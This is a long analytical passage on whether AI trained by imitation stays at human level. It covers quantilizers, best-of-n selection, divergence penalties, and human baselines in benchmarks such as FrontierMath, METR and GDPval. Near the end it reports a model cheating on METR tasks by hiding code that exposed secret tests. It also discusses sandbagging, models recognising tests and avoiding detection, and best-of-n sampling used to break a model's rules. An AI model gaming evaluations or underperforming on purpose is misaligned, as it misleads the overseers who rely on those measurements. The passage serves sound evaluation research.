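Developers can't train a capable model on data from the best people alone. In practice they start with a model already trained on everybody's text, then train it further on data from the chosen few. The base distribution, meaning the range of actions the model learned in the earlier training and their probabilities, still contains what everyone else knew. The model may fall back on that distribution in situations the chosen demonstrators never faced.

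*UniMaia* trained a chess model to play at a requested human rating. The model was built on a frozen network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than a club player. The training data included no players rated below 600, and when asked for a rating far below that, the model partly reverted to stronger play, probably because of the original network. A developer who trains a powerful general model on recordings of a few electricians should expect it to revert in a similar way on jobs the recordings don't cover.

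Asking for a level above the data is just as unreliable. In Maia-3, the strongest version of Maia in *Chessformer* (2026), a rating is a blend of two learned settings, one for a rating of 0 and the other for 5000. A user could ask for 4000, but the strongest humans are rated about 3000, so nobody knows what kind of player that would be, because no human games show it.

### Predictors and imitators

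Yudkowsky thinks the idea of a human limit misunderstands what training on human text requires of a model. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that a language model learns by predicting the next word, and that predicting what someone will write can take far more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's author picked the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads the page from left to right sees the product first, so to predict the primes it has to factorise the number, which can be practically impossible.

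Ordinary writing also contains difficult predictions of this kind. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, so a model would need to know how nature behaves to predict it well. People also spend hours on text that the model has to predict one word at a time, with limited computation for each word. Yudkowsky adds that an actress who can predict your mistakes can play you convincingly without being as error-prone as you are. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

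Yudkowsky's claim is compatible with the proof that an imitator is average, because the proof concerns how well a model acts at τ = 1, while he is talking about what it must know to predict well. A perfect predictor of club chess players would foresee each of their blunders but would still play at their level, since it would make the same blunders as often as they do.

The list of primes is more worrying because it makes the author look more capable than he is. Someone who saw only the web page would think he could factorise enormous numbers. If a model learned to predict the page perfectly, a user could type in a new number and get its factors, which the author couldn't supply. The model would match the level of the record, which can be well above what any demonstrator could do. Milder cases are common. A published proof omits the months of failed attempts, and a textbook chapter reads as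 if it was written straight through. A developer who wants a system at a mathematician's level would do better to train on her working notes, including the dead ends, than on her published papers.

One reader of the post accused Yudkowsky of defending a modest claim, that the training task is prediction, while his title makes a much bigger one about what the models are. A network doesn't necessarily learn everything that would improve its predictions. A model trained on records of dice throws could in theory predict them better if it knew exactly how each hand moved, but the records don't contain this information, so it will give each number a one in six chance. Other readers defended the post as claiming only that the training task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this.

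Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that human brains are predictors too, because they constantly predict their next sensory input. If so, being a predictor can't by itself make a model's thinking inhuman.

Chess gives some evidence on how far the argument applies in practice. Maia-2 uses one set of weights for all ratings, according to *Playing Dumb* (2026). A user picks one of 11 rating categories, the lowest for ratings below 1100 and the highest for 2000 and above, and the choice changes how the network processes the same board. So the same weights produce both a beginner's blunder and a strong player's reply. A developer who sets such a model to play at 1100 limits how it plays but doesn't remove its ability to play better.

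In *Matilda*, superhuman chess ability helped mainly with predicting the very strongest human players. The paper combined Maia-3 with the analysis of a chess engine much stronger than any person. This reduced the prediction error by only about half a per cent for players rated 2500 to 2800, who are already very strong, but by 4.3 per cent for players at 2800 to 2900, 11.9 per cent at 2900 to 3000 and 21.9 per cent above 3000. The engine helped more at the top partly because Maia-3 had so few examples of the strongest players to learn from and partly, according to *Matilda*, because exact calculation is what distinguishes players at that level.

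Knowing the best chess move helps little in predicting what an ordinary player will do, but it helps a lot in predicting a grandmaster. If other skills work the same way, the pressure Yudkowsky describes is weak when the demonstrators are ordinary people and strong when they are the best in the world. Training on elite demonstrators would therefore push a model harder to develop abilities beyond theirs, and their level already leaves the smallest margin for error.

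Whether imitation stays at the level of the people imitated is still a practical question for a developer who wants a human ceiling, because using only imitation would mean giving up other training methods. One reader of Yudkowsky's post thought in 2024 that the question had become academic, because companies no longer train models only to predict human text. They also train them on text written by other models and reward them for good answers.

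## How selection and reinforcement learning raise the ceiling

To get better work from a model than an ordinary person would produce, a developer can train it on more skilled people. Alternatively, the developer can train it on ordinary people, let it try many times, and keep only the best attempts. This selection doesn't need expert demonstrators, who are scarce. It favours the highest-scoring answer, even if only one demonstrator in a thousand would have given it, whereas sampling at a low temperature favours the most common answer.

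The citation study of physicists, which split a paper's citations into the author's factor Q (σ = 0.46) and luck (σ = 0.97), allows a rough comparison of the two routes. A model that copies a physicist at the 99th percentile of Q writes papers cited about 2.9 times as often as the median physicist's. If the developer instead copies the median physicist, has the model write a hundred papers, and publishes the best one, that paper would be at about the 99th percentile of luck and get more than nine times the median number of citations. Selection therefore gives a much larger gain, provided somebody can identify the best paper before anyone has cited it.

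A grader will rarely be that good. If the grader's scores have a correlation r with the luck factor (on a log scale), a paper that the grader puts at the 99th percentile is typically only r × 2.33 standard deviations above the median. With r = 0.3, it gets about twice the median citations, which is worse than copying the better physicist. Selection ties with copying the better physicist at r = 0.46 / 0.97, or about 0.47. Some of the luck, such as who read the paper, isn't visible in the paper. The safety researchers who compared research proposals agreed barely more often than chance before discussing them. In mathematics, where a program can check the answer, the grader is nearly perfect and selection works very well.

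### Keeping the top fraction

Selection also finds actions that score well for reasons nobody intended. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit this in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, for instance one learned from people. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by its probability in the base distribution. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that the base distribution allows.

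MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer rates. A system that only maximises the score might do so by giving people another fatal illness first. Hardly any person would do that, so a quantilizer is unlikely to either.

How unlikely follows from a short calculation. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies the probability of each surviving action by 1/q. An action's new probability P(a) is therefore never more than p(a)/q, where p(a) is its probability in the base distribution. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

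expected harm = Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a)

Selecting from the top fraction q of the demonstrators' actions raises expected harm by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose the demonstrators would do something harmful once in 10,000 times, and q = 0.01. The quantilizer may then do it up to once in 100 times, though it reaches that rate only if the harmful act always scores in the top 1 per cent. To guarantee a rate of at most one in a million, a developer would need demonstrators who would do it at most once in 100 million times, which no developer could check by watching them.

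The guarantee is unusually attractive because deriving it doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the harm is. MIRI adds that no other method gets a better expected score under the same limit. But the limit offers little reassurance where ordinary actions already do a lot of good and a lot of harm. For example, a doctor's drastic treatments may kill some patients and save more. If the score favours treating the wrong patients, a quantilizer could multiply the deaths without saving anyone.

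Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves a version of this objection. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee. He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball table) in which the score was a poor measure of what the designer wanted. The pinball score, for instance, rewarded trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table indefinitely.

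In all three tasks, the systems that learned to maximise the score got high scores but did the real task badly, and the quantilizers did it better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. Carey points out that a trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one. The shortage of data probably also hurt performance, since the top 1 per cent of 3,835 hopping runs is only about 38 runs.

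### The best of n attempts

A simpler method is best-of-n, in which the model makes n attempts and a grader keeps the one with the highest score. Each attempt has a rank u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best) among everything the model might produce, and all ranks are equally likely. The chance that the best of n attempts has a rank below u is uⁿ. Its density is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹, and its average rank is

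∫ u × n uⁿ⁻¹ du = n / (n + 1), for u from 0 to 1

The best of 99 attempts is, on average, at the 99th percentile of single attempts. Best-of-n can make an act at most n times as likely as it is in a single attempt, because the probability density of the best attempt's percentile is never more than n.

Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved a model by its divergence from the base distribution:

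D = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / p(a))

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n the formula gives log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this value is only an upper bound, although researchers had treated it as exact. For a model with just two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 for a thousand attempts. For language models the bound is nearly exact, according to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), because any one wording of a long reply is so improbable that the model rarely produces the same reply twice.

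Beirami and colleagues also analyse a method that draws attempts until one passes a fixed score, which is equivalent to a quantilizer. If a fraction q of attempts pass, the method needs 1/q draws on average, has a divergence of log(1/q), and accepts attempts with an average rank of 1 − q/2. The table compares two ways to reach the 99th percentile on average.

| Method | Average number of attempts | Divergence | Largest possible increase in any one act |
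|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.02 | 50 | 3.9 | 50 times |
| Best of 99 | 99 | at most 3.6 | 99 times |

Best-of-n looks better on divergence, and Beirami and colleagues recommend it for that reason, although they note that drawing until an attempt passes gets better results with the same amount of computation. The last column matters more for a developer worried about rare disasters, and the quantilizer does better there.

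LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. In a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, someone who co-wrote a proposal for risk-averse AI described training a quantilizer as an open problem. These views seem too pessimistic for short answers, where a program can make 50 attempts and stop at the first that passes. They are fair for long tasks and for very small values of q, since keeping the top billionth takes a billion attempts.

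Anyone who can run the model can also select among its outputs. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n sampling with a score that favours harmful outputs is an effective way to get a model to break its rules. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a user who asks 10,000 times and can recognise the answer has a 63 per cent chance of getting it. A ceiling on the model's typical output therefore doesn't stop a patient user from getting outputs above it.

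### Selecting runs and selecting steps

Suppose a task has fifty steps. The developer could have the model complete the whole task a hundred times and keep the best run, or have it try the first step a hundred times, keep the best attempt, and do the same for each later step. Both methods use 5,000 attempted steps, but they produce very different systems.

A demonstrator would match the best of a hundred whole runs about once in a hundred tries. If the developer instead selects the best of a hundred attempts at each of fifty steps, every step is at about the 99th percentile. If the steps are independent, the chance that a demonstrator would do this well on all of them is 0.01⁵⁰, or one in 10¹⁰⁰, so no demonstrator would ever produce such a run.

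Suppose the quality of a run is the sum of its steps' quality, and each step follows the same bell curve. A run with every step at the 99th percentile is then about 16 standard deviations better than the median run. A run at the 99th percentile overall is only 2.33 standard deviations better, which requires its steps to average just the 63rd percentile. A developer who assumes both methods deliver "99th-percentile work" will badly misjudge one of them.

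Selecting at every step also weakens the limit on harm. Selecting among whole runs with q = 0.01 makes any harmful run at most 100 times as likely. Selecting with q = 0.01 at each of 50 steps could make it up to 100⁵⁰ times as likely, which is no useful limit. MIRI notes that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games for this kind of reason. In one of her examples, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then later runs the file as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but a million of them could encode a dangerous program.

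To keep the whole run within a factor of 100, the developer could allow each of the 50 steps an increase by a factor of only 100^(1/50), or about 1.10, which means discarding the worst 9 per cent of attempts at each step. With the same bell curves, this typically produces a run at about the 89th percentile, so selecting whole runs gives a better result within the same limit. But selecting steps is often more convenient. A programming assistant does this when it tests each change before making the next, and it can perform well above its demonstrators without further training.

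### Paying a penalty for straying

Instead of discarding attempts, a developer can change the model itself with reinforcement learning. To keep the model close to human behaviour, developers often subtract a penalty for divergence, so that training maximises

average reward − β × D

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result gives each action a probability proportional to p(a) × e^(reward/β). Hubinger and colleagues see this as one more way to condition a predictor, much like a prompt, because it reweights things that the model already thought possible. They are unsure how well that picture fits models trained on human feedback.

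A penalty on divergence is looser than a quantilizer's limit, because it constrains the average and not each act. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6, and raises the harmful act from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 100. A different system with the same divergence could commit the act 57 per cent of the time:

0.574 × log(0.574 / 0.0001) + 0.426 × log(0.426 / 0.9999) ≈ 4.6

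Whether training finds that system depends on the reward, but the penalty alone won't prevent it.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem. The base distribution is only a model's guess about a person, and the guess is weakest in situations the person never faced. Suppose a trusted clerk would never pay an unknown account. An imitator trained on only some of her records can't rule out such a payment, so it might give it a probability of one in a thousand. A system that makes the payment one time in a thousand has no divergence from the imitator, yet it does something the clerk never would.

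Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could describe the demonstrator and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The argument has four steps.

1. Take any program that describes the demonstrator correctly so far. There is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
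2. Both programs fit the records equally well, so no amount of past data can tell them apart.
3. If the added rule takes Δ bits to write, the longer program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the shorter one's weight.
4. Once the event happens, a system trained on reward can switch to the reward-maximising behaviour, and its total penalty is only about Δ bits.

More training data barely helps, because it only makes new events slightly harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the difficulty of describing the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

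The one-off divergence fits more easily within the limit on a long task, because the total allowed grows with each token. For illustration, suppose a developer tolerates a divergence of 0.05 nats for each token that an agent writes. Over a million tokens, the total allowed is 50,000 nats, or about 72,000 bits, which is enough for a rule as long as a nine-kilobyte program.

Real models aren't ideal reasoners over all programs, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. But they found part of the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was then close to the state of the art. Mixtral was reluctant to rule out simple behaviour, and a system trained on reward, with a penalty for straying from Mixtral, exploited this. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic. The theory also assumes that getting nearly the maximum reward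 is dangerous in itself, but whether it is depends on the reward. The weakness still affects quantilizers. A quantilizer's probability of harm is at most 1/q times the imitator's, which in a new situation may be far higher than the person's.

### An imitator that asks

One remedy is for the imitator to defer to the demonstrator when its predictions are uncertain. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a shortlist of the most plausible descriptions of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any description on the list gives it. If one description gives action A 60 per cent and B 40 per cent, and another gives each 50 per cent, the imitator does A half the time and B 40 per cent of the time. The remaining 10 per cent of the time, it hands the decision to the demonstrator.

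In their worked example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million possible descriptions of her. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,300 of which needed a recommendation. The imitator asked her about 487 times per run on average and made the other 96 per cent of the recommendations without her. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

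Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer over time, and that an event that is extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The second guarantee is very weak, because with the settings from the restaurant example, their formula gives a limit below 100 per cent only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The imitator's good record in the example is therefore better evidence than the theorem. They also assume that the true description of the demonstrator is among those the imitator considers, which they concede is often unrealistic for people.

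The 2024 paper proposes using this cautious imitator, rather than an ordinary one, as the base distribution. This changes the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". In theory this solves the problem of new situations, but the proposal is untested because nobody has a practical way to compute the cautious imitator for a large model. It also needs a person who stays available and can still answer when the situation is new to her too.

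### Past the human range in games

The clearest examples of reinforcement learning improving on imitation come from games. To build AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, DeepMind first trained a network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from strong players' online games. The network predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, and on its own it played like an amateur. DeepMind then trained a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. This copy beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of games.

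In the final version of AlphaGo, a network trained to imitate human players suggested moves, because its suggestions were more varied than those of the version improved through self-play. A search through possible continuations then chose among them, with help from another network that had learned from self-play to judge who was winning. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Its strength therefore came partly from selecting very strictly, at every move, from what people might play.

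AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, and in 2017 it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a comparable network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played Go worse.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, gives a cleaner measurement of the imitation stage. DeepMind trained it on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, then on about 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The resulting imitator ranked above about 84 per cent of human players. The median player in the top 22 per cent is at the 89th percentile, so the imitator was a little worse than its typical demonstrator, even after the extra training on stronger players' wins. After reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself, AlphaStar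 ranked above 99.8 per cent of players. Both rankings come from DeepMind's 2019 paper in *Nature*.

Reward training has no built-in stopping point because each round selects from what the last round produced. Suppose a developer makes a hundred attempts at each task, trains the model on the best attempts, and repeats the process with the new model. One round can make an act at most 100 times as likely. After ten rounds the limit is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, and the original demonstrators hardly matter. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used the best attempts in this way to train Llama 2, its 2023 language model.

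Taking the reward from people doesn't limit a system to human ability. In inverse reinforcement learning, a developer works out what goal an expert seems to be pursuing and trains a system to pursue it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that the system can become better than the expert at reaching that goal.

### How much current models depend on reward

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every leading language model was trained on reward, with a penalty for straying from a base model that only predicts text. At that time, the reward came mostly from people's ratings and was used to make models helpful and polite.

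Since then, reinforcement learning has become a main source of models' ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which started as a model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek trained it on problems whose answers a program could check, without human examples of how to reason through them. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to over 70 per cent. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its presentation showed that the company had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the original training on text.

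Companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so outsiders can't put a figure on reinforcement learning's share of training in 2026. But the ability of the human demonstrators doesn't cap models trained this way. Human text gives them a starting point and a lot of knowledge, and after that their limit depends on the reward. When a program checks the results, as with proofs and software tests, the reward keeps favouring improvement beyond the best human. When people grade the results, the limit is roughly what the graders can recognise as good, and training may also teach the model to impress them.

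A developer who wants to keep the model's capability tied to the reference human's could limit total selection, counted by multiplying the n of each best-of-n round. A limit of 100 would allow one round of best-of-100 or two rounds of best-of-10. Nobody trains a competitive model under a limit that small. After thousands of rounds of reward training, the demonstrators' level no longer indicates the model's, so the developer has to measure the model's level directly.

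## Testing whether a system has reached its ceiling

Measuring a model's level requires comparing it with real people, and small choices in how this is done can determine the result. Suppose a developer has set the ceiling for bookkeeping at the level of a licensed accountant. The test then has six steps.

1. Recruit accountants who fit the written description of the reference human.
2. Choose tasks that cover the skills under the ceiling and that none of the test-takers has seen.
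3. Fix the accountants' time, tools and pay.
4. Run the model on the same tasks under the same conditions, then run it again with the best tools and prompts a user could give it.
5. Decide what will count as a breach before anybody sees the scores.
6. Repeat the test after every change to the model or to the tools around it.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the system and the person under equal conditions, which makes the comparison fair. But users won't hold the system to a person's conditions, so a developer also needs the second run in step 4. In the persuasion experiments, the AI did about as well as coached debaters when it was limited to human speed, and clearly better without that limit. A developer who ran only the equal-conditions test would have underestimated its level.

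*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, says a developer should state how many people took the human test, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives a reason for such rules: readers can't fully interpret a claim about a model's ability without knowing how a professional would do on the same task.

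When testing whether a system has reached its ceiling, a human score that is too low does less harm than one that is too high. If the accountants are tired or badly paid, the developer stops too soon and loses some usefulness. If they do unusually well, or the model does unusually badly, the developer can pass the ceiling without noticing. In ordinary benchmarking, by contrast, too low a human score is a serious flaw because it makes AI look superhuman too early.

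### Forty mathematicians against one model

On 30 March 2025 the research group Epoch AI held a contest of this kind in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which it had advertised in *FrontierMath competition*. The contest used FrontierMath, the group's collection of original mathematics problems, which range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that Fields medalists find challenging. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty people took part in eight teams of four or five. They included undergraduates with very strong competition records and people who had PhDs or were working towards one.

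The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. Seven problems were general, and sixteen were research-level, in four areas that Epoch AI had matched to the participants' expertise. Epoch AI dropped an eighth general problem because a participant had written it. The top three places won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received an honorarium of $150. The teams were compared with OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium setting, which was then the leading model on FrontierMath.

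The average team solved 19 per cent of the 23 problems, and the teams together solved 35 per cent. The model solved 5, or 22 per cent. Epoch AI also reweighted the results, because 70 per cent of the contest problems were research-level, compared with 40 per cent of the full collection. The table shows how the model's position depends on the baseline.

| Human baseline | Human score | o4-mini-medium | The model is |
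|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% | Above |
| Highest-scoring teams | 26% | 22% | Below |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 22% | Below |
| Average team, reweighted | 30% | 37%, reweighted the same way | Above |
| Average team, reweighted | 30% | 19%, its actual score on the full collection | Below |
| At least one team, reweighted | 52% | 37% or 19% | Below |

The fourth and fifth rows differ because the reweighting was inaccurate. It predicted that the model would score 37 per cent on the full collection, nearly twice its real score. Epoch AI suspected that the contest problems from the easier tiers were easier than others in those tiers, and estimated that the most informative human baseline was between 30 and 50 per cent.

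The average score is too low to be a sensible human reference because no team had specialists in all four advanced areas. The pooled score is too high because it gives people eight tries at each problem and the model only one. If each team had had an independent 19 per cent chance of solving each problem, the eight teams together would have solved about 81 per cent of them (1 − 0.81⁸). They actually solved 35 per cent, which means that they mostly solved the same problems, as copies of one model tend to do.

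Comparing eight teams with a model is fairer if the model gets several tries. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that o4-mini had solved 33 per cent of the old FrontierMath problems at least once in 20 runs, compared with 19 per cent in a single run at the medium setting. A developer should therefore decide whether the ceiling applies to one attempt or to the best of many, and give the people and the model the same number of attempts.

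The humans were also short of time. A team of five had about 59 person-minutes per problem, and a team of four had 47. Epoch AI now estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest ones several days. The model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thought people would do much better with more time, so the contest measured what a strong mixed team can do in an afternoon and probably understates what the same people could do in a month.

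Twenty-three problems are too few to separate the baselines. A model that solves 5 of 23 could have a true success rate from about 10 to 42 per cent (a 95 per cent interval), which includes the average team's score, the best teams' scores and the pooled score. The model leads the average team by about half a problem.

### FrontierMath since the contest

Newer models have surpassed these baselines. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's 2026 model, scored 50 per cent on the three tiers of difficulty that the contest drew on. That is about the top of the range Epoch AI proposed for humans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems. The score matches 40 correct answers out of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

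These scores are not directly comparable with those of the 2025 teams because the test has changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a second version, released in June 2026, fixed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. If the contest problems were typical, about ten of the 23 had errors, and a team with the right answer may have got no credit. A developer who relies on a human baseline has to keep the exact questions, check them again after any correction, and rescore both the people and the model.

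A system may also score higher if its developer has seen the questions. OpenAI, which made o4-mini, paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Epoch AI withholds some problems from OpenAI to check whether this access affects scores. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 42 per cent of the withheld ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the 2025 contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved exactly the same five problems as o4-mini, which suggests that o4-mini's result didn't depend on OpenAI's access.

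### How other tests choose their humans

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation in which players get no instructions and have to work out the goal. Ten members of the public try each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and the Foundation considers only games that at least two of them finish. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by counting moves. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by number of moves and uses the person at the upper median as the reference, for example third place out of four or five.

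This makes the reference human vary from level to level. If all ten people complete a level, the baseline is the sixth best, roughly an average member of the public. If only two complete it, the baseline is the second best. The baseline is therefore an ordinary person on easy levels and a talented one on hard levels, even though the Foundation recruits everyone in the same way.

A system's score for a level is

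(human moves / system's moves)²

with a cap at 115 per cent. A system that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a system can't make up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. A system could therefore reach the human baseline with far more computation than any person has, which is fine for measuring how fast it learns but not for judging how much work it could do.

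OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses professionals as its reference humans. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or designing a part, which take seven hours on average. The professionals had to have at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with the human's without knowing which was which.

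The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as or better than the professional on 47.6 per cent of the 220 tasks in the main test. That was in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The figure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals could score above 50 per cent. If it tied on 10 per cent of tasks, it would win 45 per cent and score 55, so anyone defining a breach of the ceiling has to decide how to count ties.

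The judges agreed only 71 per cent of the time. If one piece of work is always better and the judges make independent mistakes, each judge picks the better piece about 82 per cent of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. A system that was worse than the professionals at every task would then still win about 18 per cent of comparisons. If a developer set the limit at a 15 per cent win rate to leave a safety margin, even the weakest model would exceed it.

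The testing nonprofit METR compares models with skilled people by the length of the tasks the models can complete, mostly in software and machine learning. A task's length is the time it takes a person, and METR gives each model about eight attempts at each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks it estimates would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Long tasks are expensive to test on people, so their lengths are partly estimates, and an error in an estimate moves the ceiling.

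### Half the time or four times out of five

METR's headline figure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, but it also publishes an 80 per cent horizon. In February 2026 these were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, though a later correction cut the first to about 12 hours. If the ceiling were a day's work by a software engineer, the model would be well above it at the 50 per cent horizon and far below it at the 80 per cent horizon.

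The gap is large because a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × ln(T₅₀ / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, T₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, and k is the steepness. At p = 0.8 the left side is 1.39, and the February figures give ln(870 minutes / 63 minutes) = 2.63, so k is about 0.53. If we extend the curve, the model would reach 95 per cent reliability only on tasks of about three minutes or less, and it would succeed one time in five on tasks that take a person about 200 hours, although METR has too few long tasks to check the second estimate.

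The point on the curve that matters depends on the purpose of the ceiling. An employer who replaces a bookkeeper needs a system that gets the accounts right nearly every time, so the threshold for usefulness should be a success rate of 80 per cent or higher. An intruder can try the same break-in repeatedly, so even a one in five chance of success is dangerous. A developer who uses the 80 per cent horizon to show that a system is safe therefore understates the danger.

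### Cheating and hidden ability

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't get a usable number. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. On some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on another it extracted the source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) worked out the 50 per cent horizon in three ways:

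| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. There were few such tasks to begin with. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

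Counting a cheat as a failure is a bad rule when testing for a ceiling, because the model may also have been able to do the task properly, though the rule makes sense when testing whether the model will work honestly. The cheat is also evidence of ability, since a system that can find hidden source code may be close to a ceiling on hacking. A developer could record the cheat under that skill, fix the flaw in the test and run the task again. Until the task has been rerun, it is safer to count it as a success.

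A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment, so a model of this kind can at least tell that it is being tested. METR was reassured that the bad behaviour was easy to see, and said it would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR's access to the model's raw reasoning helps detect sandbagging only if that reasoning is honest. Another check is to train a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, the ability was probably there already.

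More often, a model scores low because its testers didn't elicit its best performance. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points by prompting it to check its work and using software to keep the best of four attempts. A gain of that size would have taken Claude Opus 4.1's win rate past 50 per cent. The effect was much larger in one ARC-AGI-3 game, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness, which is software that manages a model's memory and tools. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

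GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on the harness, the software around the model. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that it scored 62.7 per cent through the benchmark's standard interface and 99.9 per cent through one with OpenAI's settings. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom OpenAI quotes, said that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and had effectively reached human parity. OpenAI says its settings don't specifically target the benchmark. The Foundation avoids special harnesses in its official scores because it wants to measure the model, not the cleverness of the people who built the harness. The higher figure is the relevant one for a ceiling, since users will have the harness.

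Companies usually work hard to make their models score well. A ceiling reverses this incentive, because a developer may sell the system only if its score is low enough. An outside tester would help, provided it can publish what it finds. METR did its June evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

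### Skills that an average hides

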